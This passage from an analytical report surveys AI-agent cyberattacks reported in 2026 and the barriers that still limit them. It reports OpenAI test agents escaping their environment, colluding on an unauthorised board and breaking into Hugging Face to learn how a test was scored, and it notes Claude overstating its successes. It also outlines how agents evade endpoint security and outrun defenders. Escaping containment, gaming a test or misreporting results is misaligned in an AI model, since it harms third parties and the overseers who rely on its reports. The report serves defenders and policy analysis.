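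The company called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That description is generous, since people approved the key steps, but Claude clearly did far more than give advice. Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution, but no independent agency had confirmed it when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers and which organisations they had attacked. Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders can't check the campaign's few successes.

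### Four days in Taiwan's government systems

In early July 2026, a group of AI agents attacked the Taiwanese government. Dream, an Israeli security company, reconstructed the attack from an archive of nearly 1,400 files that the operator had left exposed online, and published its findings on 12 August.

The operator had combined Hermes and OpenClaw, two freely available programs for running agents, so that up to eight agents could work at once on different targets or techniques. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the agents attacked in 12 waves over roughly four days. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

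The system also ran "Learning Cycles", its own label for searches of vulnerability databases and published security research for techniques that suited its target, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes how the agents followed a link in the code of a government website to a public guide to the national login system. Dream called this decision fully autonomous. A good human hacker would have done the same, but agents had often missed such less obvious routes on the Nuwa lab's cyber ranges.

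The agents then scanned a nuclear safety agency, a government email system, the government's IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies. This is the most alarming part of the story and the least well supported. Inc. Russia pointed out that Dream provided no evidence that the agents had got into the nuclear agency or any of the energy companies. The best-supported result is the theft of staff records and passwords.

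SecureWorld called the attack "fully autonomous", but Dream itself called it "near-autonomous". Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, told Inc. Russia that the published data shows a high degree of automation but doesn't prove that every stage ran without people. He thought someone probably chose the target, prepared the servers and wrote the task. Denis Kuvshinov of Positive Technologies, another Russian security company, thought the important question was whether anyone made decisions after the launch, such as which flaw to use or which server to attack next.

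Kuvshinov's test is better, because an attack can be autonomous even if a person set the goal. It is uncertain whether this attack passes. Dream reported that the attackers had built the system to adapt without human help, but someone may still have read the results and changed the instructions between waves.

People also did a lot of work before the launch. Dream noted that a system like this needs someone to adjust the model to the task, coordinate the agents and tune the rules they use to choose their next step. The case is therefore poor evidence about what a novice could do.

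The agents got in through exposed interfaces, debugging tools left switched on, weak passwords and badly configured logins. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, said in TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* that the agents had "invented nothing new". CyberScoop described the agents' AI models as open-source, but according to Inc. Russia, Dream could not identify the model, so we can't use the attack to judge how good open-weight models are.

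We also don't know who carried out the attack. CyberScoop described the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers, while OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* noted only that the operator used Chinese and that Dream had not attributed the attack to a specific group. According to Tenable, Taiwan's government confirmed the attack without publicly blaming any state.

### A hundred websites for $5,000

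An attacker who wants money can be much less selective about victims. On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan with Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched the attacks because the hacker had left Cairn's control panel open to anyone.

According to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters report from October, the hacker gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland estimated that they had used about $5,000 worth of tokens. From these figures we can work out roughly what the campaign achieved for the money:

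| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 ÷ 1,200 | About 8%, or one site in 12 |
| Cost per site attacked | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | About $4 |
| Cost per site breached | $5,000 ÷ 100 | About $50 |

The campaign was large in scale but had little depth. It cost $50 to breach an online shop, but the attacker couldn't choose which one. An attacker who wanted Tarnbrook's designs could spend $4 on its website, but would probably fail. Trying again might not help, because if the agents can't find a weakness in a site today, they probably won't find one tomorrow.

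The costs are also rough. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* noted that the $5,000 is an estimate, not a confirmed bill. The estimate leaves out the hacker's time and servers, though an attacker with stolen access to a model might pay nothing for tokens. The agents seem to have used both Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which may be why each attempt cost so little compared with the roughly $85 for a single attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6.

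A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. If failed attempts took as long, the agents did more than three years of work in less than a month, so they must have been working on about 40 sites at a time, which no lone hacker could do by hand.

Fagerland was also impressed by some of the techniques. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main website, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. They then spent hours working out how to make it run their commands. Capture-the-flag tasks hardly test this kind of choice about what to attack.

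But "breached over 100 companies" suggests more than the hacker is known to have achieved. The agents gained initial access by breaking into websites, and the hacker seems to have wanted a lasting foothold in shopping and payment systems. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site contained only product support information. Deere, which makes farm equipment, saw no sign of access to sensitive data. Cummins, which makes engines, was investigating a report about a website run by a supplier. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had stolen.

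Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged an incident to Reuters, but most other victims did not reply. The count of over 100 seems to be based largely on activity recorded in Cairn. If the agents exaggerated their successes, as Claude did for GTG-1002, the true number could be lower.

Fagerland had found about two dozen cases of people using Cairn maliciously. This hacker attacked the most sites but was probably no better than the others at getting into them. According to Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, the AI hacking tools that NorForge follows typically succeed about 10% of the time.

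Some AI-run attacks achieve nothing. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another Chinese-speaking hacker, who used a DeepSeek model to find and attack targets on its own. The model found more than 25,000 installations of a business program called n8n in China, but every one required a login, and the attempt led to no break-ins, CybersecAsia reports. The hacker had stolen data from three organisations by hacking them manually. Failures like this are probably much more common than published cases suggest, because a failed attack leaves no victim to report it.

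### Turning security updates into attacks

The Cairn hacker's agents had to look for a weakness on each site separately. Finding one flaw that thousands of sites share takes less work, and security updates are a good place to look. When a software maker fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. A flaw is called an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day, when a fix exists but many people haven't installed it yet.

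On 17 November 2026, Google reported that it had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system used several AI models. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), it compares popular web applications before and after an update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it without waiting for anyone's approval. Google said it had never before seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop".

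The models in ExploitBench also worked from the code of a fix. But V8 is much better protected than most web applications, so exploit_agent could be useful with far less skill than Mythos Preview.

The same server contained data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, planting backdoors on web servers and removing other hackers' backdoors. The stolen data suggested that the operator, who had written comments in Russian, was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* pointed out that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent had led to any of the thefts. The operator could have got in by guessing passwords. A comment in one file also described the system as a "pilot". Google has good evidence that the system existed and could attack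 sites on its own, but much weaker evidence that any of its attacks succeeded.

An earlier campaign shows more clearly what attackers can achieve with an n-day exploit built by agents. In late August 2026, attackers began exploiting two newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, office software for managing printers. According to GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic, one attacker used hundreds of agents, with OpenAI's coding tool and a DeepSeek model. NDTV reported that the attacker compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. They stole login details from 280 of the victims and secrets belonging to the operating system or the whole domain from 147. In at least one case, they took control of the domain within minutes of getting in.

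The attacker needed just under four hours to get from an empty workspace to the first successful break-in, and later compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The agents probably contributed more in the four hours, when somebody had to understand the flaws and write a reliable exploit, than in the 26 seconds. Once an exploit works, an ordinary script can send it to thousands of servers, and NotPetya spread from machine to machine without any AI.

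It is less clear how much of this the attacker did personally. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports only that the attacker "likely" used AI to build and test exploits and to make the list of targets.

Google also said that these systems generate a lot of suspicious traffic, leave recognisable traces in their code and sometimes invent details or even targets. It therefore expects spies who need to stay hidden to use them selectively. After the PHP fixes of 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, many of them probably written with AI. Defenders still had to spend time testing each one.

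### What the zero-day counts can and can't show

If AI made attackers much better at finding vulnerabilities, we might expect them to exploit more overall. Google's threat intelligence group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

| Exploited vulnerabilities, monthly average | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
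|---|---|---|
| All | About 11 | About 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Others, by subtraction | About 3 | About 7 |

If Google's totals include the zero-days, as assumed in the last row, exploitation of already disclosed flaws (n-days) more than doubled, while zero-days rose by a little over a third. This fits Google's view that most of the growth came from n-days, and it fits what exploit_agent and the PaperCut attacker did.

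Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, when attackers exploited 22. They exploited an average of 11 a month over the eight months, but without August the average is between nine and ten, which isn't much more than in 2025. We can't tell from one month whether a steep increase has begun.

Google warned against reading too much into the monthly numbers. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, so a single busy group, or a large software company disclosing many flaws at once, can noticeably change the count (ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* quotes the warning).

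Even a steady rise in Google's count of exploited zero-days would not show how much AI has helped attackers, because Google counts these flaws whether or not attackers used AI to find them or write the exploit. Google also counts a zero-day only after someone notices the attack, so the number rises when detection improves and falls when attackers hide better.

Defenders' use of AI also affects the figures, because it can contribute to attacks even when the attackers don't use AI. Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, partly because researchers now use AI to search for flaws. Every disclosure gives attackers information they can use. For example, an AI system built by defenders found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of the announcement, and five more did so within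 a week.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the rise in zero-days may be small because AI is good at exploiting known flaws but not yet at finding important new ones, or because attackers are finding many and keeping them secret. He thought secrecy less likely. But the first explanation is less convincing than it would have been a year earlier, because OpenAI's tests of Astra and the PHP case show that AI systems have helped find serious zero-days in major software. Perhaps few attackers had access to such capable models by August, or attackers didn't need zero-days to get what they wanted.

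### Old weaknesses, found faster

In November 2026, Britain's NCSC said it had recorded several incidents involving autonomous hacking tools since September, and that the attackers had got into organisations' systems and disrupted their work. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* summarises the findings from a TechCrunch report.

These attackers' tools searched for systems that anyone could reach from the internet, tried lists of weak passwords and misused badly protected interfaces meant for software developers. None of the attackers needed a new vulnerability, or even a known one that the victim had failed to patch. The weaknesses they used came from years of hurried or neglected IT work. According to the NCSC, AI tools can now find in minutes weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

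India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, had reached the same conclusion in October, writing that AI found and exploited "conventional weaknesses" faster and more thoroughly than human attackers. The agreement matters because neither agency sells security products, although both have long told organisations to fix such weaknesses and may welcome a conclusion that supports their advice.

The FBI's alert of 13 November gives a better idea of the damage. It concerned ARTEX, a free hacking kit that works with various AI models and that attackers had used against real organisations since at least August. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Attackers took personal information about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another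 case, they used a cloud backup service to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. The FBI said the kit let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns, which supports RAND's conclusion about novices with agents. But the alert describes successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often such people fail.

These cases probably understate what the best models could do on a real network. An attacker who can get in with a weak password has no reason to pay for a model that can break out of a browser's sandbox, and the FBI found that cheap Chinese models were the most common choice in the ARTEX setups that attackers ran. The cases also don't show how agents would do against a company that has fixed the basic security problems, because the agents mostly attacked networks that had them. The only evidence on that comes from tests on networks like Zero Energy.

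### The attack nobody ordered

AI agents have also attacked a real network without anyone wanting them to, unlike in the cases above. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026. IDM reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model and got access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and suspected an autonomous AI system. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

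METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly kept separate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. That figure measures how much they communicated, not how many hacking steps they took. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

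Hugging Face hosted ExploitGym, the test the agents were supposed to be solving. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers, but METR thought the main aim was to understand how the test was scored. People had set the original task, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so the attack is the clearest example so far of agents selecting and attacking a real organisation without human direction.

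Critics have objected to descriptions of the agents as "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the agents had done "exactly what they were trained to do", communicating because their training had rewarded it. He also called the security of the test environment "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne attributed the incident to negligence, not a super-capable AI. He is a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he had little reason to exaggerate the company's failings. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that it knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without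 any input from humans*.

If the critics are right, OpenAI's carelessness explains how the agents reached the internet, but not how they got into another company's servers. The break-in matters more for judging what AI can do to a victim, because an attacker would have no reason to confine the agents.

It is unclear how much skill that part took. Gulf News, citing OpenAI, reported that the agents had used stolen credentials, one of the oldest ways into a network, while SlashGear reported that they had exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's servers. They could have done both. Very few attackers could run 700 agents on one of the world's most capable unreleased models, and we can't estimate a success rate from a single incident.

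### Who reports these attacks, and how far each one got

Most of these reports come from companies with something to gain. Anthropic sells Claude, and used its report on GTG-1002 to argue that companies should adopt AI for defence. Google promoted its AI Threat Defense products in the same announcement as exploit_agent. Dream, NorForge, GreyNoise, Gambit and Palo Alto Networks all work in security, as do most of the experts who commented on the cases. OpenAI, which called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented", has a different interest: it faces a lawsuit, so it has reason to draw attention to its models' surprising abilities rather than to its security.

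These interests give the companies a reason to stress how new and how autonomous an attack was, but they don't make the reports false. Some details, such as the passwords Claude made up, were not good publicity for anyone. The claims about the speed of attacks and their use of old weaknesses deserve the most trust, because the NCSC, the FBI and CERT-In describe the same pattern.

| Attack | Furthest stage with good evidence | What people did | Main source |
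|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Data theft, at a handful of about 30 targets | Chose the targets; approved exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and what to take | Anthropic, whose model the attackers used |
| Taiwan | Theft of over 2,500 personnel records | Built and tuned the system and probably chose the target; their role after the launch is disputed | Dream, a security company |
| Cairn hacker | Initial access to over 100 websites; data theft unconfirmed | Set the agents on online shops, with instructions of under 100 characters | NorForge, a security company, with checks by Reuters |
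| PaperCut | Theft of login details from 280 victims, and of system or domain secrets from 147 | Unclear | GreyNoise, a security company |
| exploit_agent | Exploits launched automatically; no proof that they caused the thefts | Built the system; approved no individual attack | Google, which sells security products |
| British incidents | Intrusion and disruption | Used autonomous hacking tools; few details are public | NCSC, a government body |
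| Hugging Face | Access to internal datasets and credentials | Set a hacking test; nobody chose the target | Hugging Face, the victim; OpenAI, whose agents did it; and METR |

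## What still stops AI from carrying out the most complex attacks?

As far as we know, none of these attacks did damage on NotPetya's scale. Most of the attackers weren't trying to, since they had other goals, such as stealing passwords. There are several reasons to think an AI agent would fail if an attacker wanted it to cross a well-defended network undetected and then shut down a waterworks. Some of those reasons are much less convincing now than they were in January 2026.

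### Thirty-two steps in a row

Long attacks leave more room for mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single mistake ends the attack. Its chance of completing a 32-step attack such as The Last Ones is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per step, the chance is 72.5%. A small difference in reliability on each step can therefore decide whether a long attack succeeds.

An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. If each try has a 19% chance of success, all ten will fail about 12% of the time, so at least one will succeed about 88% of the time.

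| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 99% | 72.5% | Over 99.9% |

Evidence from early 2026 suggested that mistakes stopped agents. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on capture-the-flag tasks at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The agents quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required a long plan. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they seldom worked out what had gone wrong or switched to another approach. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of agents on a live network, also cites earlier work in which scores on isolated tasks poorly predicted success in a whole attack.

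But the calculation underestimates how often agents that can correct their mistakes will succeed. If the agent with a 95% success rate per step gets a second try at any step it fails, with the same chance of success, it will complete each step 99.75% of the time and the whole attack 92% of the time. The improvement comes from noticing failures and trying again, not from greater skill. Agents got much better at this during 2026. On Zero Energy, the Astra models repaired broken tools and tested new ideas when they got stuck.

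The calculation overestimates how often agents that lack a necessary skill will succeed. It treats each step as an independent chance event, but an agent that doesn't know how to get past a certain server will probably fail there on every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy.

Claude Mythos Preview's first results on The Last Ones show a milder version of this. The model completed three of ten attempts, which is what we would expect from an agent with a 96.3% success rate at every step. If all the steps had been equally hard, its failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. They ended after about 18, so the later steps were probably harder, though seven failures are too few to be sure.

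The calculation also leaves out defenders. Suppose the 95% agent can repeat a failed step as often as it likes, but half of its failures alert a defender, who removes it from the network. Its chance of finishing is about 44%. If every failure gets it removed, the chance falls back to 19%. Defenders may also notice some of the successful steps, which would lower the chance further.

Unreliability no longer stops the best models on at least some networks where nobody responds to an attack. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted nearly 43 hours, and every completed run succeeded. To predict how an agent would do on a defended network, we also need to know how many mistakes it can make before someone reacts.

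### Getting past the defenders

Most tests of AI hacking don't measure whether the AI can avoid detection. *StealthBench* (2026), which proposes a way to measure this, criticises existing benchmarks for recording what agents achieve but not how.

Exercises with human hackers give some idea of how much defenders matter. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described its own team's test attacks on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, one organisation's security team stopped the first intrusion, and the test could continue only by assuming that the attackers had already got in. The other's team received alerts but largely let the attack continue. CISA eventually took full control of the domain at both organisations.

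Security teams often fail to act on alerts because they get far too many. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to real attacks, or between two and 13 a day. An agent at Tarnbrook could set off a dozen alarms without anyone looking at them. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a proposal for automating more of security teams' work, explains that companies have automated detection and some immediate responses, but people still have to judge which alerts are real.

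The agent frameworks that attackers use now are fairly easy to detect. In November, Google judged that they "trade stealth for velocity", Help Net Security reported. Google has deployed rules for detecting ARTEX, the hacking kit in the FBI's alert, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Sally Vincent of Exabeam told the magazine that defenders can also look for unfamiliar tools or sudden changes in activity, which can expose even an attacker who logs in with a valid password.

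Google expects these attacks to get stealthier as the models and tools improve. The attacks in its evidence may also be noisier than the average current attack, because investigators are more likely to catch noisy ones.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour and can block a program or cut a machine off from the network. *BypassGym* (November 2026) tested whether five models could get a malicious program running on machines protected by six commercial EDR products. With a guide to evading detection, the agents had workable strategies for getting past the products. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve the results.

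But the test covered only a small part of an attack. The researchers gave the agents the malicious program and reset the machine between tests. The agents only had to get the program to run on one machine, without spending the next 15 hours moving through a company's network while a security team read the alerts.

Prinos and Brush of Horizon3.ai tested NodeZero, an automated attack-testing product their company sells, on an eight-machine network protected by a commercial security product, Microsoft Defender XDR. No person was defending the network, but in early trials Defender restricted user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero from stealing passwords or moving between computers. NodeZero achieved almost nothing in several consecutive runs.

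Defender had an advantage because alerts had accumulated from earlier trials and it already rated the machines as high-risk. Prinos and Brush had to clear the alerts between runs for NodeZero to make progress. A real intruder would usually face a system with a lower risk rating at first, but a failed attempt might raise it to a similar level. The 88% chance of success in ten tries assumes that every try is equally likely to work, which is doubtful if each failure puts the defences on higher alert.

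AI can also do some of the defending. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers faced AI defenders who had a 30-minute head start. The head start was critical because it let the defenders tighten the firewall before the attackers' first scans arrived. But in one exercise, the attacker compromised 11 machines whether or not the defender detected it early. The defender hadn't replaced credentials that the attacker might have stolen, and had locked itself out of its own systems.

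These results may already be out of date. A similar study, *Synthetic APTs* (2026), used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, a model that got only halfway through The Last Ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of either Astra model against defenders who respond.

An agent may not need to hide if it can finish before anyone reacts. According to the German magazine article *Googles Red Team zerlegt agentische Angriffsketten*, Google's team of attack testers said in August that agents often reach their goal before an analyst has seen the alert, but Google gave no figures for real attacks. The claim is still plausible for weak networks, since some attackers who used ARTEX gained administrator access in under three hours.

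It is less plausible for well-protected ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, which would give a team working in shifts plenty of time to respond. But this margin is shrinking. GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours.

Zero Energy had no security team, so its results provide no evidence about whether a model could "evade a capable security operations team", in the words of Peter Haigh of the NCSC (quoted by Infosecurity Magazine). Diario TI reports that Haigh thought such attacks would be detectable, but that detection would help only if the defenders reacted in time.

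### Networks that nobody designed

A simulated network has a few dozen machines at most, and someone planned what each one does. A real company may have thousands, including servers that nobody remembers installing. An agent at Tarnbrook might find three machines labelled "drawings backup" and spend a day on the wrong one. The agent would probably also have to deal with cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked.

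The attacks in Taiwan and on online shops have shown that agents can break into real systems, and they can also operate from the cloud. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case that Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems and ran a group of AI agents from there. In under six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of other people's credentials. But the agents used the cloud mainly as a base for attacking others, so the case doesn't show how well they could find their way through a large company's cloud accounts to reach a particular file.

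Messy networks also help attackers. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, Britain's NCSC reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting internet-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or getting in through remote-access services. A company with many neglected systems offers more opportunities for all four. In the Nuwa lab's *AgentCyberRange*, AI agents also found some flaws that nobody had planted for the test.

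Whether the mess helps an attacker more than it hinders them depends on what they want. An attacker who will settle for any pump maker in Europe could accept the Cairn hacker's success rate of about one site in 12, but one who needs Tarnbrook's designs has to deal with Tarnbrook's network, whatever it is like.

AISI's test also began after the break-in, and AISI, as quoted by Mathur, says an attacker would still have to obtain initial access. Booz Allen's results weaken that objection, since Claude Opus 5 took over the firm's simulated network from outside in every attempt. There is still no public evidence of an agent breaking into a large, well-defended company that someone else chose and finding its way to a specific goal.

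### From the office to the machinery

An attacker who controls every office computer at Tarnbrook can read the designs, delete the payroll and lock everyone out, but may still be unable to damage the factory. The computers that run the production line may be on a separate network, use different software and accept commands that only someone who knows the machines would understand. The attacker has to find out which controller runs which pump, and which settings would do harm. Even if he sends the right command, a mechanical valve may release the pressure, or a worker may press the stop button.

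Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC, considers such protections one reason cyberattacks have so far caused harm but not catastrophe. In Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025), he said that computer systems that people's safety depends on tend to have fail-safes. His other two reasons were that the most dangerous abilities have belonged to capable states that fear escalation, and that defenders can usually put the same technology to good use. He thought AI called those two into question, but he didn't say the same of fail-safes.

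A recent attack on Poland's energy system gives a better idea of what sabotage requires. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

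The attackers got in through exposed VPN access, which lets staff reach a network from outside (Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026)). They then affected the points where power producers connect to the grid (TechNadu's *Poland Cyberattacks Surged in 2025, Suspected Pro-Russian Actors Targeted Critical Infrastructure*). They had also prepared two wipers, programs that destroy data, which CERT Polska named DynoWiper and LazyWiper.

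According to *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026), the attack reached both office systems and industrial equipment but disrupted only communications. A wind farm can keep generating electricity when its operator loses contact with it, and the heat supply also continued.

In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) revealed that the attack had also targeted a second heat and power plant. There, the attackers used a route that investigators had never seen before, involving a private APN, a closed mobile network that an organisation can use to connect its equipment. The investigation took more than three months.

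The attackers were probably experienced. CERT Polska linked them to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB. Consistent with this, Britain and the EU have blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026).

To match or surpass the attack in Poland, an AI agent would have to get into dozens of sites, reach their industrial equipment, prepare destructive programs and be ready to use them everywhere on the same day. To cause a blackout, it would also have to take enough power off the grid at once, in a way that operators couldn't quickly undo. The attackers in Poland broke in and caused destruction, but they didn't stop the electricity. Britain's NCSC said that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked.

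AI is already good at parts of such an attack. The Cairn hacker's agents seem to have worked on about 40 websites at a time, more targets than the whole Polish attack is known to have had. Wipers are ordinary programs, and writing malware is among attackers' most common uses of AI. It is less certain that AI can handle the industrial part. Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range three times in ten, but that range had planted weaknesses and no defenders.

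Agents may also find it harder to learn by trial and error in a power plant. The Astra models got through Zero Energy by testing one idea after another. While a failed experiment on a server might leave only a line in a log, one on a turbine might shut it down and bring an engineer to investigate. An attacker could practise on an identical turbine first, but that takes money and access to the right equipment, which an AI model can't supply by itself.

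An attacker can still do a lot of harm without understanding any machinery, because factories also depend on ordinary computers to order parts and ship goods. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover halted production and cost the company about £196 million directly, and the NCSC said it contributed to Britain's economy growing only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. The difficulty of physical sabotage therefore protects us less from economic damage than from explosions and blackouts.

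### The work that people still do

In most of the AI-run attacks so far, a person chose the target, paid for the computers and decided what to do with whatever the agents stole. An agent that can't do these tasks can't run a whole criminal business, but the tasks may take a person very little time.

Human approval is a much bigger obstacle to large-scale attacks than to a single ambitious one. In the Chinese spying campaign that used Claude, human operators were involved at only four to six decision points, according to *BlueSTAR*. If each decision took ten minutes, five would take less than an hour and would hardly slow down an attack on one ministry. The same five decisions at each of the 1,200 sites that the Cairn hacker attacked would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

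Attackers are already removing the need for human approval. Help Net Security reported that in early September 2026, Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. About ten weeks later, Google announced that it had found exploit_agent, which operated without human approval.

Agents can choose targets too. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents in Taiwan went from one government system to others connected to it. But choosing a reachable target is easier than choosing one that serves a purpose. To decide whether Tarnbrook is worth attacking, an agent would have to know what its operator wants, who might pay for the designs and how much trouble the theft would cause. People can tell it most of that in a paragraph, so this probably won't hold attackers back for long.

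Agents now do some of the work of running an attack's infrastructure. In the campaign that Mandiant investigated, agents working without help fixed problems as they arose and changed the internet addresses the attack came from. But attackers still have to pay for the models or steal access to them, and Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of their main obstacles.

The operators also make basic mistakes, such as leaving their files or control panels open to the internet. In principle, an agent could check for these mistakes. Attackers who already check for them are less likely to appear in reports.

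Collecting the money seems to be the part of an attack that AI has changed least. Google found a server on which attackers used an automated system to sort and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. That makes the stolen data easier to sell, but a thief still has to find a trustworthy buyer or persuade a victim to pay, and then move the money without getting caught. No public case seems to show an agent doing all of this alone. This obstacle would matter little to a state that wants secrets or a blackout, since neither requires anyone to pay.

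The table shows the state of each barrier in early December 2026. "Fallen" means the best models now get past it reliably, at least in tests. "Weakened" means they get past it sometimes or in part. "Untested" means there is no good public evidence either way. "Standing" means no agent is publicly known to have overcome it, and there is some reason to think it still holds.

| Barrier | State | Main reason |
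|---|---|---|
| Reliability over many steps, with nobody responding | Fallen | Both Astra models took over Zero Energy in every completed run |
| Security software on individual machines | Weakened | Both Astra models took over Zero Energy despite its automatic protection software, but Defender stopped NodeZero when it was already on alert |
| A capable security team | Untested | Zero Energy had none, and no published test has put an Astra model against one |
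| Unfamiliar networks with ordinary weaknesses | Weakened | Agents have broken into many real organisations, but they fail at most of those they try |
| A large, well-protected company chosen in advance | Untested | The hardest tests used small simulated networks |
| Reaching industrial controls | Weakened | Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts |
| Causing a blackout or lasting physical damage | Standing | No agent is known to have done it, and the attackers in Poland failed to stop the electricity |
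| Choosing targets and approving steps | Weakened | exploit_agent needed no approval, but people usually still set the goal |
| Running the infrastructure | Weakened | Agents can manage parts of it, but people still obtain the models and computers |
| Collecting the money | Standing | Agents can sort stolen data, but no public case seems to show one turning it into money alone |

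## How soon do attackers get the strongest models, and can defenders keep pace?

The Astra models had their safeguards switched off when they took over Zero Energy. An attacker who wants Tarnbrook's designs can't simply buy a model without safeguards, so he has to get past them, use someone else's account or wait for an equally good open-weight model. A laboratory may therefore reach a capability months before criminals can use it. Defenders can spend those months finding and fixing their own weaknesses if they have access to the better models.

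### Choosing the customers

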